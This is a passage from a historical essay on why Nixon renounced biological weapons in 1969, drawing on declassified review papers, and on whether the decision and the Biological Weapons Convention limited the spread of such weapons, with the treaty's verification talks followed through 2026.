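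The states that worried Fisher in 1966 also had enemies closer to home. Egypt and Israel, for example, had more reason to watch each other than a factory in Arkansas. The American decision might have changed very little for such countries.

The Soviet Union is the hardest case. Ed Regis called Nixon's decision naive because the Soviet Union and others went on making biological weapons after signing the treaty banning them. Tucker, reviewing Regis's history of the American programme, replied that many more states would probably have pursued the weapons if the United States had not discredited them by ending its own programme.

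Both could be right, because they are talking about different parts of the calculation. A rival that will build the weapon whatever the leader does has the same p1 and p0, so it adds nothing to the gain from renouncing. But it makes the hedge more valuable, because the leader may one day need to respond. A rival might even see the leader's withdrawal as an opportunity, in which case its p0 would be higher than its p1 and renouncing would do harm. Tucker was thinking of the other states, which had not yet decided.

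There is some sign that Nixon's renunciation influenced Soviet diplomacy. The Soviet government had insisted on one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons, but in the spring of 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological ones. Wright thinks the renunciation may have been important in this change. But the Soviet Union secretly kept its biological weapons, so this is only evidence that the renunciation affected Soviet treaty policy, not that it limited the Soviet weapons program.

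Renouncing the weapon can benefit the leader even if it has little influence over other countries. With the numbers in the table, renouncing benefits the leader if it lowers each possible acquirer's chance of getting the weapon by more than six percentage points, which means an average of 0.6 fewer acquirers across ten countries. Persuading just one of the ten to abstain would therefore be enough. However, nobody can measure a six-point change in a government's intentions, and the threshold would be higher if each new owner harmed the leader less.

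In the foreword to *Symposium on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1970), Meselson wrote that Nixon's decision should encourage other nations to renounce biological weapons, but that its effect would depend heavily on how the government carried it out. He wanted Fort Detrick to do open research on disease and the Army to demilitarise Pine Bluff, or perhaps dismantle it. Other governments would have more reason to believe the promise if they could see the United States keeping it.

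The leader's example also matters less if the leader has little to lose by giving up the weapon. If the weapon and the hedge were together worth only 0.4 instead of 3, the leader would gain from renouncing the weapon in all three cases in the table, even the expensive one, where renouncing prevents hardly any acquisitions. A diplomatic gain of more than 2.5 would have the same effect with the weapon's value unchanged. A president who thought biological weapons were nearly useless, or that giving them up would win enough goodwill, could therefore have made Nixon's decision without accepting Meselson's argument about cheapness.

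## Why did Nixon end the offensive programme?

By 1969 the argument that a cheap weapon hurts the strongest state was in print, and Meselson had made it to senators, but this does not show that it influenced Nixon. The government has since declassified the main papers of the review that led to his decision, along with minutes of the meetings. Officials wrote these in secret, so if they seriously feared cheap weapons in other countries' hands, they could have said so freely.

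### The review that Laird asked for

Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, started the review on 30 April 1969 by telling Kissinger he was increasingly concerned about the structure of the chemical and biological programmes, national policy on them, and the government's "public posture". Kissinger ordered the review in May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969) and gave the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group until 5 September to finish it. Its topics included America's standing abroad, relations with allies, legal questions, costs, environmental controls and public affairs.

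Laird had reason to worry about publicity. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after the Army tested a nerve agent there. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group attributed the controversy to four recent developments: accidents and disputes over testing, transport, disposal and overseas storage; the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam; new arms control proposals; and pressure from Congress. On 4 November 1969, while the review was still under way, congressional negotiators agreed to cut the research budget for chemical and biological weapons by $10.5 million, or about 11 per cent.

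The Pentagon held up the study. Laird wanted to include the views of every interested part of his department and to see the papers on important questions as his staff drafted them. The delay worried Kissinger's staff and Ronald Spiers, the State Department official who chaired the group, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the published documents, also records that Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, told Kissinger his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government still had no position.

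The Pentagon ended up divided. Laird's office wanted to limit biological work to defensive research, destroy the old stocks of mustard gas, and make no more lethal chemicals until binary weapons were ready. (A binary weapon holds two fairly harmless chemicals that mix to form a nerve agent after firing.) The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep a full biological capability and the existing chemical stocks.

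The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, also contributed, and Nixon thanked it in his public statement. In the meetings, Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, and Vincent McRae of the White House science office raised most of the scientific doubts about the weapons.

In a summary of the group's October draft, National Security Council staff described lethal biological weapons as hard to control and probably redundant in a nuclear war, and judged that retaliation with them would come too late. They concluded that the weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" and that the political damage from keeping them would be unacceptable. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs already favoured research for defence only.

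The staff also described germs as "relatively inexpensive" and wrote that virtually any industrial nation could produce them. But they did not treat this as a reason for the United States to end its programme. They added that no nation was known to consider biological weapons an important part of its security.

### Kissinger's question on 30 October

Kissinger chaired a meeting of senior agency officials on 30 October. The minutes, published as the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), contain the clearest reference to proliferation in the review.

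Kissinger asked whether germs were easier to produce than some other effective weapons. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, said they were and added that they would be highly effective against civilians. Kissinger then asked whether countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could.

Nobody followed up on this. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency, which handled publicity abroad, remarked that germs would work extremely well in air-conditioned buildings. Kissinger then turned to whether the United States would ever use biological weapons first.

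Kissinger's question could support either side. If poorer states could get biological weapons before nuclear ones, the United States had a reason not to develop the weapon for them, as Meselson had argued. It also had a reason to keep a means of retaliating, as the Joint Chiefs wanted. Kissinger asked the question during a discussion of how effective biological weapons were, and the minutes do not show which conclusion, if any, he drew.

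Vannoy argued that the military needed a flexible response, because if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear arms, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. When Kissinger asked why anyone using nuclear weapons would also need germs, Vannoy said it depended on how much destruction the United States wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared.

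Vannoy described how incapacitating agents could be used to attack an island. Within two to four days the defenders would come down with a high fever lasting a week or ten days. Kissinger asked whether this would kill people who were already weak, and Vannoy accepted that some children, elderly and sick people might die. McRae said there was little data for judging whether the weapon would work, even on an island.

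Kissinger also came close to arguing for restraint. He noted that the biological programme had a low priority, that attention from senior officials sometimes raises a programme's priority, and that low interest was itself "a form of tacit arms control". This suggests he saw some value in neglecting the weapon, but he was commenting on how governments behave and did not connect the point with poorer states.

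The meeting ended with seven instructions for revising the options paper, including clarifying the difference between offensive and defensive research and adding Britain's draft treaty as a separate issue. None of them concerned how easily other states could acquire germs, although everyone present had just agreed that it was easy.

### What the options paper left out

The group finished the revised paper on 10 November. On whether to keep a lethal biological capability, it gave three arguments against:

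- The area that known agents would affect was uncertain.
- The United States did not appear to need a lethal capability to deter a strategic biological attack.
- Keeping one would limit American flexibility in supporting arms control.

None of these three reasons concerns the spread of the weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had given essentially the same reasons in its draft of 15 October, so nobody had removed an argument about proliferation at the last stage.

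The changes between the two versions favoured the Joint Chiefs, who had asked for a better balance. In October the group wrote that a lethal capability "is not necessary" for deterrence, and in November that it "does not appear necessary". The November paper also added the argument that keeping the weapon would preserve a strategic option and a hedge against technological surprise at very little extra cost. In the debate over keeping the weapon, its low cost appeared only as a reason to keep it. The Army colonel at Fort Detrick had given Meselson a similar reason for making anthrax six years earlier.

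The November paper did acknowledge in its background section that a state with even a limited modern industrial base could acquire crude chemical or biological weapons, and that this "need not be expensive". Elsewhere it reported the United Nations experts' warning about proliferation, listed a lowering of the barriers to chemical weapons as a drawback of using tear gas, and argued that joining the Geneva Protocol would strengthen international restraints on the use and spread of chemical and biological weapons.

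Their discussion of the British draft treaty comes closest to Meselson's argument. They wrote that if the United States gave up lethal germs, it would be in its interest to get other countries to promise the same. But they gave this as a reason to support the treaty after deciding to give up the weapon, and did not predict that other countries would hold back because the United States had.

The order of the decisions partly explains the omission. The group first asked how useful biological weapons would be to American forces, and only later considered treaties and world opinion. The American programme's effect on other states' choices did not fit easily into either stage. Still, the paper listed other kinds of drawbacks, including how an enemy might interpret the use of incapacitating agents. If a senior official had considered proliferation a main reason to stop, it could easily have gone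 on the list.

Fisher had warned other departments about the danger of proliferation in 1966, but it had not become part of the case against the American programme.

### The president's meeting

On 17 November, Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum with four options: a full biological capability, incapacitating weapons only, offensive and defensive research, or defensive research alone. He recommended defensive research, with only enough offensive work to prevent technological surprise. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the memorandum, the minutes of the next day's meeting and several later papers.

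His memorandum summarised the case against biological weapons. Nuclear forces already deterred a strategic biological attack. The effects of germs were uncertain, and incapacitating agents had doubtful value for deterrence or retaliation. Using them in a first strike might help, but it could lead to escalation, and most nations would consider it illegal. Research would be enough to protect against surprises. Proliferation is not among these reasons either.

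The National Security Council met in the Cabinet Room on the afternoon of 18 November. Nixon opened by calling the topic a "difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge".

General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented their case for keeping the programme. He said biological weapons were mainly valuable as a deterrent, and would give the United States a modest ability to respond if deterrence failed. Without them, it would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or with nuclear weapons, which risked escalation. The programme was the only one in the non-communist world. Agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, and about 80 per cent of the programme's budget went on research. Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days, and the government would lose that head start if it closed the plant. The Chiefs also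 pointed out that it was hard to verify what an enemy had.

There was a reasonable case for keeping a retaliatory capability, since a fifth of a small budget would give the United States a 30-day option instead of one that would take years. DuBridge replied that the value of this capability was unclear, because the disease might take two weeks to appear and retaliation another two weeks, and nobody knew how far the disease would spread. Laird was firmer, saying that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the United States should renounce biological warfare while continuing research and immunisation.

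After DuBridge spoke, Wheeler said the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and wanted a minimal research programme aimed at defence. This was close to what every other agency had recommended, so the strongest opposition to the decision had largely disappeared before Laird spoke.

Laird mainly wanted chemical and biological weapons to be treated separately. "We are falling into a bad trap," he said, because people who opposed biological warfare also opposed chemical warfare, which he thought necessary for deterrence. He warned that the United States was about to lose its chemical capability. Nixon agreed that the distinction was important. He suggested moving some programmes to the health department, where the government could still get the information it needed, and said this "relaxes the scientists".

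Much of the remaining discussion was about presentation. Nixon called public relations very important and asked for a positive statement within 48 hours that would show "the right leadership" while keeping national security in mind. The minutes record no discussion of weaker states acquiring biological weapons. They omit the text of a briefing by Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, but the surviving notes for it deal with the Soviet Union.

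Nixon approved defence-only research, as Kissinger had recommended. His order of 25 November, National Security Decision Memorandum 35, began by abolishing the term "chemical and biological warfare". Officials would instead refer separately to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. Laird had told his staff during the summer that he wanted the term dropped, and he sent his colleagues another memorandum about it in December.

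### Toxins, the same argument in miniature

The order did not mention toxins, which fall between chemical and biological weapons, and newspapers soon reported a dispute over how to classify them. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a second study.

The military had few toxins to give up. It held less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins in bulk, 100 pounds of incapacitating ones and some obsolete poison bullets awaiting destruction, and it was producing toxins only for research. At the Review Group's meeting on 29 January 1970, McRae and Vannoy disagreed about the future potential of toxins. Kissinger pointed out that they had little use in retaliation. An enemy who used them first would presumably be wearing masks, and the United States had already promised not to use chemical weapons first.

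The officials worried more about credibility. McRae asked whether making toxins by biological methods would amount to building up biological production "by the back door". Richard Pedersen of the State Department said toxins were chemical but the public thought of them as biological. Kissinger feared that critics would accuse Nixon of having made a grandstand play in November. The officials settled on three options.

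| Option | What the United States could do | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| I | Develop and stockpile toxins made by any method | Admiral Thomas Moorer, one of the Joint Chiefs |
| II | Develop and stockpile only toxins made by chemical synthesis | Kissinger, DuBridge and David Packard, Laird's deputy |
| III | Research for defence only | Elliot Richardson of the State Department, Gerard Smith of the arms control agency and Frank Shakespeare of the US Information Agency |

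Option II would have forbidden making toxin weapons with bacteria but allowed making them in a chemical plant. DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, thought it would answer most of the president's critics, because the military would no longer need biological production facilities at Pine Bluff. Opponents of the option saw a loophole, because the toxin is identical whichever way it is made.

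In *What Policy for Toxins?*, which he sent to Kissinger on 20 January, Meselson (1970) recommended treating toxins as biological weapons. He argued in the accompanying letter that the United States would lose nothing important by doing so and would do much to stop anyone from fighting wars with disease. He appealed to a simple rule rather than repeating the argument about smaller states that he had made to senators.

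Smith, the director of the arms control agency, wanted to renounce all toxins. The State Department has published a memorandum to the president that, from its content, appears to be his. It argued that the military case for toxins was unpersuasive and that keeping them would do too much political damage. It would weaken the effect and credibility of the November announcement, make it harder to win support for the British treaty and complicate approval of the Geneva Protocol. The memorandum added that there was "some risk" that American interest in toxins would "stimulate further interest in them by other countries".

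Kissinger told Nixon that both Smith and Richardson saw a risk that US interest in toxins might spread them. This is the clearest case in the review of officials arguing for US restraint on those grounds. They did not say, however, that toxins were cheap or would change the balance between strong and weak states. The point also comes last in the memorandum, after several political reasons that would have been enough to support the same recommendation.

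Kissinger still recommended Option II. He doubted that toxins would be very useful, but he did not want to rule out a new field of research. He also feared that if the United States renounced a weapon made by chemical means, people would ask why it did not renounce all chemical weapons. Nixon initialled Kissinger's recommendation, but someone wrote "Option III" above the initials, and the order Nixon issued on 20 February renounced toxins made by either biological or chemical means.

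Nixon's decision was the one Meselson had wanted, and Meselson's letter may have helped. But three senior officials had independently recommended the same thing, and Kissinger, who received the letter, did not adopt its conclusion. The record therefore does not show that Meselson changed Nixon's mind.

### A weapon without a clear use

The best-supported explanation for Nixon's decision is that biological weapons had low military value. This argument appears at every stage, from the staff summary in October to the president's meeting in November, and only the Joint Chiefs contested it. In January 1970 Kissinger recalled an earlier agreement, endorsed by the Chiefs, that biological weapons would not be good strategic weapons and that nuclear weapons would be preferable.

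Intelligence about the Soviet Union supported this view. US agencies knew that the Soviet Union had everything it needed for an offensive biological programme, but they had little firm evidence of its capabilities and thought a biological first strike unlikely. They had better information on chemical weapons, including signs that about a third of the warheads for Soviet ground-launched tactical missiles and rockets in a general nuclear war would be chemical. A general could therefore point to a likely battle in which American nerve gas would matter, while Vannoy's best case for biological weapons was a hypothetical scenario involving an island.

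Tucker's view is that Nixon meant to mislead other countries about the value of biological weapons. The secret papers count against this, because officials also doubted the weapons' value when writing to one another, where they would have had no reason to repeat a false story. The doubts may still have been exaggerated. In a footnote to the November paper, the group noted that tests had shown biological agents to be controllable outside a strategic attack.

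Politics explains Nixon's public announcement better than the weapons' low military value does. The Pentagon had stopped replacing its biological stocks in August 1969, and living agents decay, so Nixon could have let most of the arsenal disappear quietly.

### Giving up germs and keeping gas

Public protest mattered, but most of it was about chemicals: the nerve agent that killed sheep in Utah, the chemical weapons stored on Okinawa and shipped around the United States, and the tear gas and herbicides used in Vietnam. If Nixon had only been giving in to protest, he would have given up chemical weapons first.

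Biological weapons were the easiest thing for Laird to concede, and renouncing them could help protect the chemical programme if the public learned to see the two as separate. Laird argued for separating them before, during and after the meeting, and Nixon's order began by doing so. Kissinger used the same reasoning in his advice on toxins, fearing that a concession on one chemical would bring the rest under attack.

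No document records Nixon saying that he would give up biological weapons to protect chemical ones. Laird argued that chemical weapons were a deterrent and biological weapons were not, so he had a military reason to treat them differently. The wish to protect chemical weapons probably affected the form and timing of the decision more than it affected Laird's view of biological weapons. The decision did not protect the chemical programme especially well, either. Mauroni thinks that Congress continued to treat the two kinds of weapon as one issue and that efforts to modernise the chemical arsenal suffered as a result.

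Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, reports that he had Kissinger brief the White House staff the day after announcing it. Kissinger was to tell them that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved it because Johnson lacked the confidence of the public and of world leaders. Nixon therefore expected to gain politically while giving up very little, so he did not need other states to follow his example.

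### Revulsion and the British treaty

Robert McElroy, in *Morality and American Foreign Policy* (1992), treats Nixon's renunciation as a case in which moral norms influenced government policy. The documents give this some support. Nixon called the subject unpleasant, and on the eve of the meeting Laird told Kissinger by telephone that "biological warfare cannot be supported by anyone". Kissinger asked the Review Group whether the United States would refuse on moral grounds to use germs first even if it could hide the attack. But Spiers, who favoured only defensive research, replied that he could imagine some circumstances for first use.

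Officials more often treated revulsion at biological weapons as something other people felt. They counted foreign opinion, international law and public hostility as reasons to give up the weapons. A moral norm can influence officials who do not share it, because a government that expects condemnation has a practical reason to avoid it. The norm's effects were also selective. In the announcement Nixon said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", but he kept the nuclear and chemical arsenals.

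Britain's draft treaty had less influence on Nixon's decision than its later importance suggests. Spiers told the Review Group that it was not a high priority and that few countries supported it, mainly because it separated biological from chemical weapons. Officials also disliked its lack of inspections, which they feared would make it harder to insist on verification in other negotiations. Kissinger advised Nixon to support it only in principle, which would bring political benefits without limiting his options.

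Britain had proposed a treaty that banned germs but not gas. This made the treaty unpopular abroad but suited Washington well, because Nixon could join an existing initiative that left gas out. The National Security Council staff had written in October that choosing defensive research would settle whether the United States could support the treaty, so they expected treaty policy to follow from weapons policy.

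### How much did fear of proliferation weigh?

Historians have given the argument from cheapness more weight than it has in the documents. Wright's evidence that it may have been decisive comes from Meselson and Swyter. Their statements show that well-informed people outside the government were making the argument, and Meselson could write to Kissinger directly. In a 2009 study of the decision, Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan include the fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" among the motives. That phrase does not appear in the November options paper, Kissinger's advice to Nixon on biological weapons, the Review Group minutes, or the minutes of the president's meeting.

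The idea behind the proliferation argument came up at a meeting where Kissinger's colleagues agreed that states could get biological weapons before nuclear ones. But according to the staff summary prepared for that meeting, every agency except the Joint Chiefs already supported defensive research. The discussion could have strengthened the agencies' view but cannot have produced it.

Chemical weapons offer another test of whether concern about poorer states drove the policy. The November paper described crude chemical and biological weapons as equally within reach of states with modest industry, and gas had already spread. Egypt had used lethal chemicals in Yemen between 1962 and 1967, whereas, according to the paper, there was no known modern use of germs. If that concern had driven policy, officials would have had at least as much reason to give up gas. They kept it because they thought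 it useful against the Soviet Union, and they barely discussed whether American stocks encouraged other countries. The comparison is imperfect because an army needed far more gas than germs to attack a city, which made gas a weaker rival to nuclear weapons.

The documents do not rule out that Nixon or Kissinger had the argument in mind. They may have accepted it without writing it down, or discussed it in private conversations that the minutes do not cover. In his public statement, Nixon hoped that "the examples we set today" would contribute to peace, which is a general version of the claim that other states follow the leader. His order also told the Central Intelligence Agency to keep watching other states' biological programmes, so he did not assume that all of them would follow.

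On this evidence, Nixon gave up biological weapons mainly because his advisers saw little use for them beside nuclear weapons, and fear of proliferation was at most a supporting reason. He did so publicly because it promised political credit and might take some pressure off the chemical programme. Proliferation played a somewhat clearer role in the decision on toxins. Two senior officials told the president that American interest in toxins could encourage others, but even they put the political damage first. When the review discussed cost, it dealt most directly with the low cost to the United States, which the Joint Chiefs used as a reason to keep biological weapons.

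## Did the decision keep biological weapons from spreading?

Few governments seem to have biological weapons programmes today, and the only large-scale biological attack of the past century was Japan's on China in the Second World War. It is hard to credit Nixon's decision for this, because the number of states with programmes peaked about a decade after 1969. The Soviet programme, the largest in history, also expanded after his announcement, even though the Soviet Union had signed the treaty against such weapons.

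### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades when it signed the BWC in April 1972. Within about two years its leaders had begun a large expansion of the programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an agency that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat ran research institutes near Moscow and in Siberia, and factories such as the one at Stepnogorsk. The military had its own laboratories and an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Cross and Carus estimate that the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, several times as many as the American programme at its wartime peak.

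Western governments learned most of this from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, left in 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, later known as Ken Alibek, left in 1992. Cross and Carus think that the programme produced effective munitions, but so little has emerged about Soviet plans for using them that historians question whether the military ever had a battlefield doctrine. Even the largest programme may have lacked a clear purpose, which American officials had also failed to find for their own.

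In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), in the Urals, and at least 66 people died. Wampler describes it as the deadliest accident in any biological warfare programme of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, an explanation that Meselson at first thought plausible. In 1992 he took a team of scientists to the city, and they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on one day in early April. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had had a biological weapons programme and said that it was over.

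For those thirteen years, the treaty gave other members no practical way to settle the question. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Only Russia has used this procedure, in 2022, over a discredited claim about American biological weapons in Ukraine.

### Why Moscow doubted Washington

Soviet leaders had some reason to think the United States was cheating too. From 1952 to 1970 the Central Intelligence Agency worked with Fort Detrick on germs and poisons for killing foreign leaders, especially Fidel Castro of Cuba. After Nixon's ban, the agency's remaining stock included smallpox, salmonella and Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, as well as the anthrax and shellfish toxin. Wampler writes that the stock could have sickened or killed millions of people. That would have required an efficient way of spreading it, which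 is much harder than storing it.

Wampler thinks the Senate's exposure of this stock in 1975 was probably one important motive for the Soviet programme. He also mentions the retired general whose book Meselson reviewed in 1964. The general had claimed that the United States could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union. Nixon's order also allowed some offensive research for defensive purposes, and outsiders could not tell where that research stopped.

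The Soviet expansion was under way before 1975, so the Senate hearings on the CIA's stock could have confirmed an existing suspicion but could not have started the programme. Cross and Carus think internal politics, bureaucratic interests and fear of enemies drove the few large military programmes, including the Soviet one.

American intelligence officers may also have encouraged the suspicion deliberately. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, wrote in 2000 that they had used double agents to try to persuade Moscow that a secret American biological programme had continued after the renunciation. Little about this operation is public, and it is unclear whether Soviet leaders believed the false reports. If Garthoff is right, one part of the US government was undermining a promise that could influence other countries only if they believed it.

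### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq first tried to start a biological weapons programme in 1972, for use against the regime's opponents, but soon gave it up. It revived the idea in the 1980s, during its war with Iran. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it rushed to fill bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. UN inspectors then spent four years getting Iraq to admit that it had made the weapons.

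Iraq is the closest match to the danger Meselson described, in which a middle-sized state without nuclear weapons turns to biological weapons when it faces a much stronger enemy. But its biological weapons did not deter the American-led coalition from attacking, and Iraq did not use them.

South Africa's white minority government started Project Coast in 1981, six years after ratifying the treaty. The programme supplied germs and poisons to covert military units, mainly for assassinations. The South Africans had learned from neighbouring Rhodesia, whose government used biological agents on a small scale against guerrillas in the 1970s. South Africa was building nuclear bombs during the same years as Project Coast, so the programme was not a poor country's substitute for them.

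Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to changes of regime. In Iraq, inspectors also deserve credit, because they destroyed the country's main biological weapons plant while Saddam Hussein was still in power.

### Counting secret programmes

*A century of biological-weapons programs (1915–2015)* (Carus, 2017) gives the fullest count, based on published evidence about every state suspected of having a programme. Of these 44 states, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one, so nearly half of the suspicions were probably wrong.

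Cross and Carus estimate how many programmes were active at different times.

| Period | States with offensive programmes |
|---|---|
| Between the world wars | 7 |
| Late 1970s | 10, the most at any one time |
| 2025 | 2 according to the US government, or 4 if Iran and China count |

Such figures may be too high or too low. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council said that misjudging the Soviet programme was the worst American intelligence failure of the Cold War, and a programme of fewer than 100 people would be much easier to hide. Still, the peak in the late 1970s is evidence against the view that Nixon's decision quickly influenced other states, because by then the United States had given up its biological weapons several years earlier and the treaty was in force.

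The current allegations come mainly from the United States. In April 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) reported on four countries' compliance with the treaty. It judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and that Iran still intends to research and develop agents for offensive purposes. It did not accuse China of having a programme but raised concerns about its compliance. According to The Washington Times (2025), the concerns included military research on germs and toxins in 2024 that used AI.

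The American list has changed a good deal. In 2005 it also included Cuba and Syria, according to Arms Control Today. In 2018 it covered only Russia, and a year later the State Department added profiles of other countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). The United States once alleged that Egypt, one of the countries that worried Fisher in 1966, had a stockpile by 1972, but by the end of 2014 the State Department had no information that Egypt was doing anything the treaty prohibits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Changes like these may reflect new evidence, a different standard of proof or politics, so the list records official suspicions and is not a count of programmes.

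### Why the treaty has no inspectors

The treaty against chemical weapons, concluded two decades after the BWC, does have inspectors. Meselson told Statecraft that the chemical industry, which had a poor public image, wanted to be seen as opposing chemical weapons. Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help negotiators work out what inspectors could see and sample.

Biology is harder to inspect because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. States also rarely keep large stocks, because they can make and load the agent when they need it. Cross and Carus cite the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors would have to be very intrusive and could still miss a violation.

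Treaty members nonetheless spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would have allowed some inspections. President George W. Bush's administration rejected it in July 2001. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that the protocol could detect cheating and feared it would put American defensive research and companies' confidential information at risk. The talks operated by consensus, so American opposition ended them. Several delegations had wanted to continue without the United States, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025).

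The worry about business secrets may have been exaggerated. Meselson, who had been on an American delegation to the negotiations, later asked Roy Vagelos, the head of the drug company Merck, what he thought. Vagelos said he would have welcomed factory inspections, since a drug's price has little to do with how the company makes it, but he would not have opened his research laboratories. Nobody from the industry's trade association had asked him. This is one executive's opinion, as Meselson remembers it. The doubt about detecting cheating is harder to dismiss. Meselson himself thinks an easily evaded protocol could do more harm than good by advertising how easy evasion was.

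### The talks in 2025 and 2026

The treaty had 189 members by December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In 2022, members agreed to put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this as an opportunity. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), by a specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, is much less hopeful. The United States submitted no paper to the working group that December. At a lunchtime event an under secretary of state suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations or flag worrying research. He added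 that it could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not explain how. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the talks, also asked whether governments would trust a system if nobody can see how it reaches its conclusions.

The working group had agreed on about half of its report by the end of its December 2025 session, and Russia kept the annual meeting of members from adopting an agenda. China had just restated its support for a legally binding protocol with verification. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They still disagreed over export controls on biological materials and technology, an issue that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026)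 describes as deeply contested. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and that Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction in earlier sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

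The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even a complete agreement would not start inspections, because the draft of December 2025 proposed only a further working group to develop verification measures that might be legally binding. A review conference in 2027 would then have to take up the recommendations.

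### Why have so few states built them?

There are four main candidates: the American example, the treaty, the weapons' limited usefulness, and the difficulty of making them.

There is little direct evidence that the American example dissuaded other states from pursuing biological weapons. Britain and France had already dropped their programmes and relied on nuclear weapons, so America's closest allies did not need its example. After 1969 the Soviet Union expanded its programme, and Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq started theirs. However, the example would have influenced governments that were secretly considering such weapons, and a decision against them would leave few traces. Carus found three states that only considered a programme, but there may have been others.

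The BWC could work even without inspectors. Meselson relays an explanation from a Soviet diplomat who negotiated the chemical treaty. Officials considering a secret programme agree that it would be easy to hide, but then someone from the foreign ministry asks what would happen if another government found out while the two were negotiating over something else. Under the treaty, discovery would prove that the head of state had lied, and leaders need other leaders to believe them. The Soviet and South African governments evidently accepted this risk.

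Cross and Carus think that governments readily ban weapons they don't want, especially if they gain diplomatic credit by doing so. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, supports this view by noting that most states with programmes had abandoned them by the time they joined the treaty. The treaty cannot have persuaded those states to give up their weapons, although it may have made going back harder. By contrast, CBW Events gives the treaty a major part in keeping the weapons rare, and one essay in Paxton's collection argues that policymakers have neglected the taboo against them.

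The best-supported explanation for the limited spread of biological weapons is that they are of limited use, which was also the main reason the United States stopped its programme. Cross and Carus point out that states with programmes have almost never used the weapons in war, and that those that did achieved little, apart from Japan in its campaign in China. No country has treated biological weapons as its most important military capability. Research on proliferation also does not support the idea that states acquire them as a stopgap while they work towards a nuclear bomb. This weakens Meselson's argument about low cost, because few weak states seem to have seen biological weapons as a cheap way to threaten cities.

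The treaty may be part of the reason biological weapons are not useful. A government can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows what it has, and Cross and Carus argue that no government could announce a biological arsenal now that nearly every state has joined the treaty. They count this as a lack of usefulness, but the treaty helps to cause it, so their ranking of usefulness far above international norms separates the two too sharply. The Soviet case is also hard to explain by usefulness alone, because a state with thousands of nuclear warheads kept an enormous germ programme. Alibek's explanation was that the two weapons did different things and could complement each other.

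The difficulty of making biological weapons probably explains why most programmes never produced an effective one, since learning to handle and spread germs takes years, but it is a weaker explanation for why so few states tried. Biological knowledge and industry have spread widely since the 1970s, while the number of known programmes has fallen. If a lack of means had been the main obstacle, we would expect the number to have risen. Difficulty is also hard to separate from usefulness, because a weapon that few teams can make reliable has little military value.

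Biological weapons probably did not spread further mainly because they were of limited use. The Biological Weapons Convention reinforced this by making them harder to threaten with and more embarrassing to own. The American decision to give up its arsenal most likely mattered through the treaty, which the United States could hardly have supported otherwise. Nobody can quantify these influences, because there are only about two dozen cases and most of the decisions remain secret.

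### Could new biology start an arms race?

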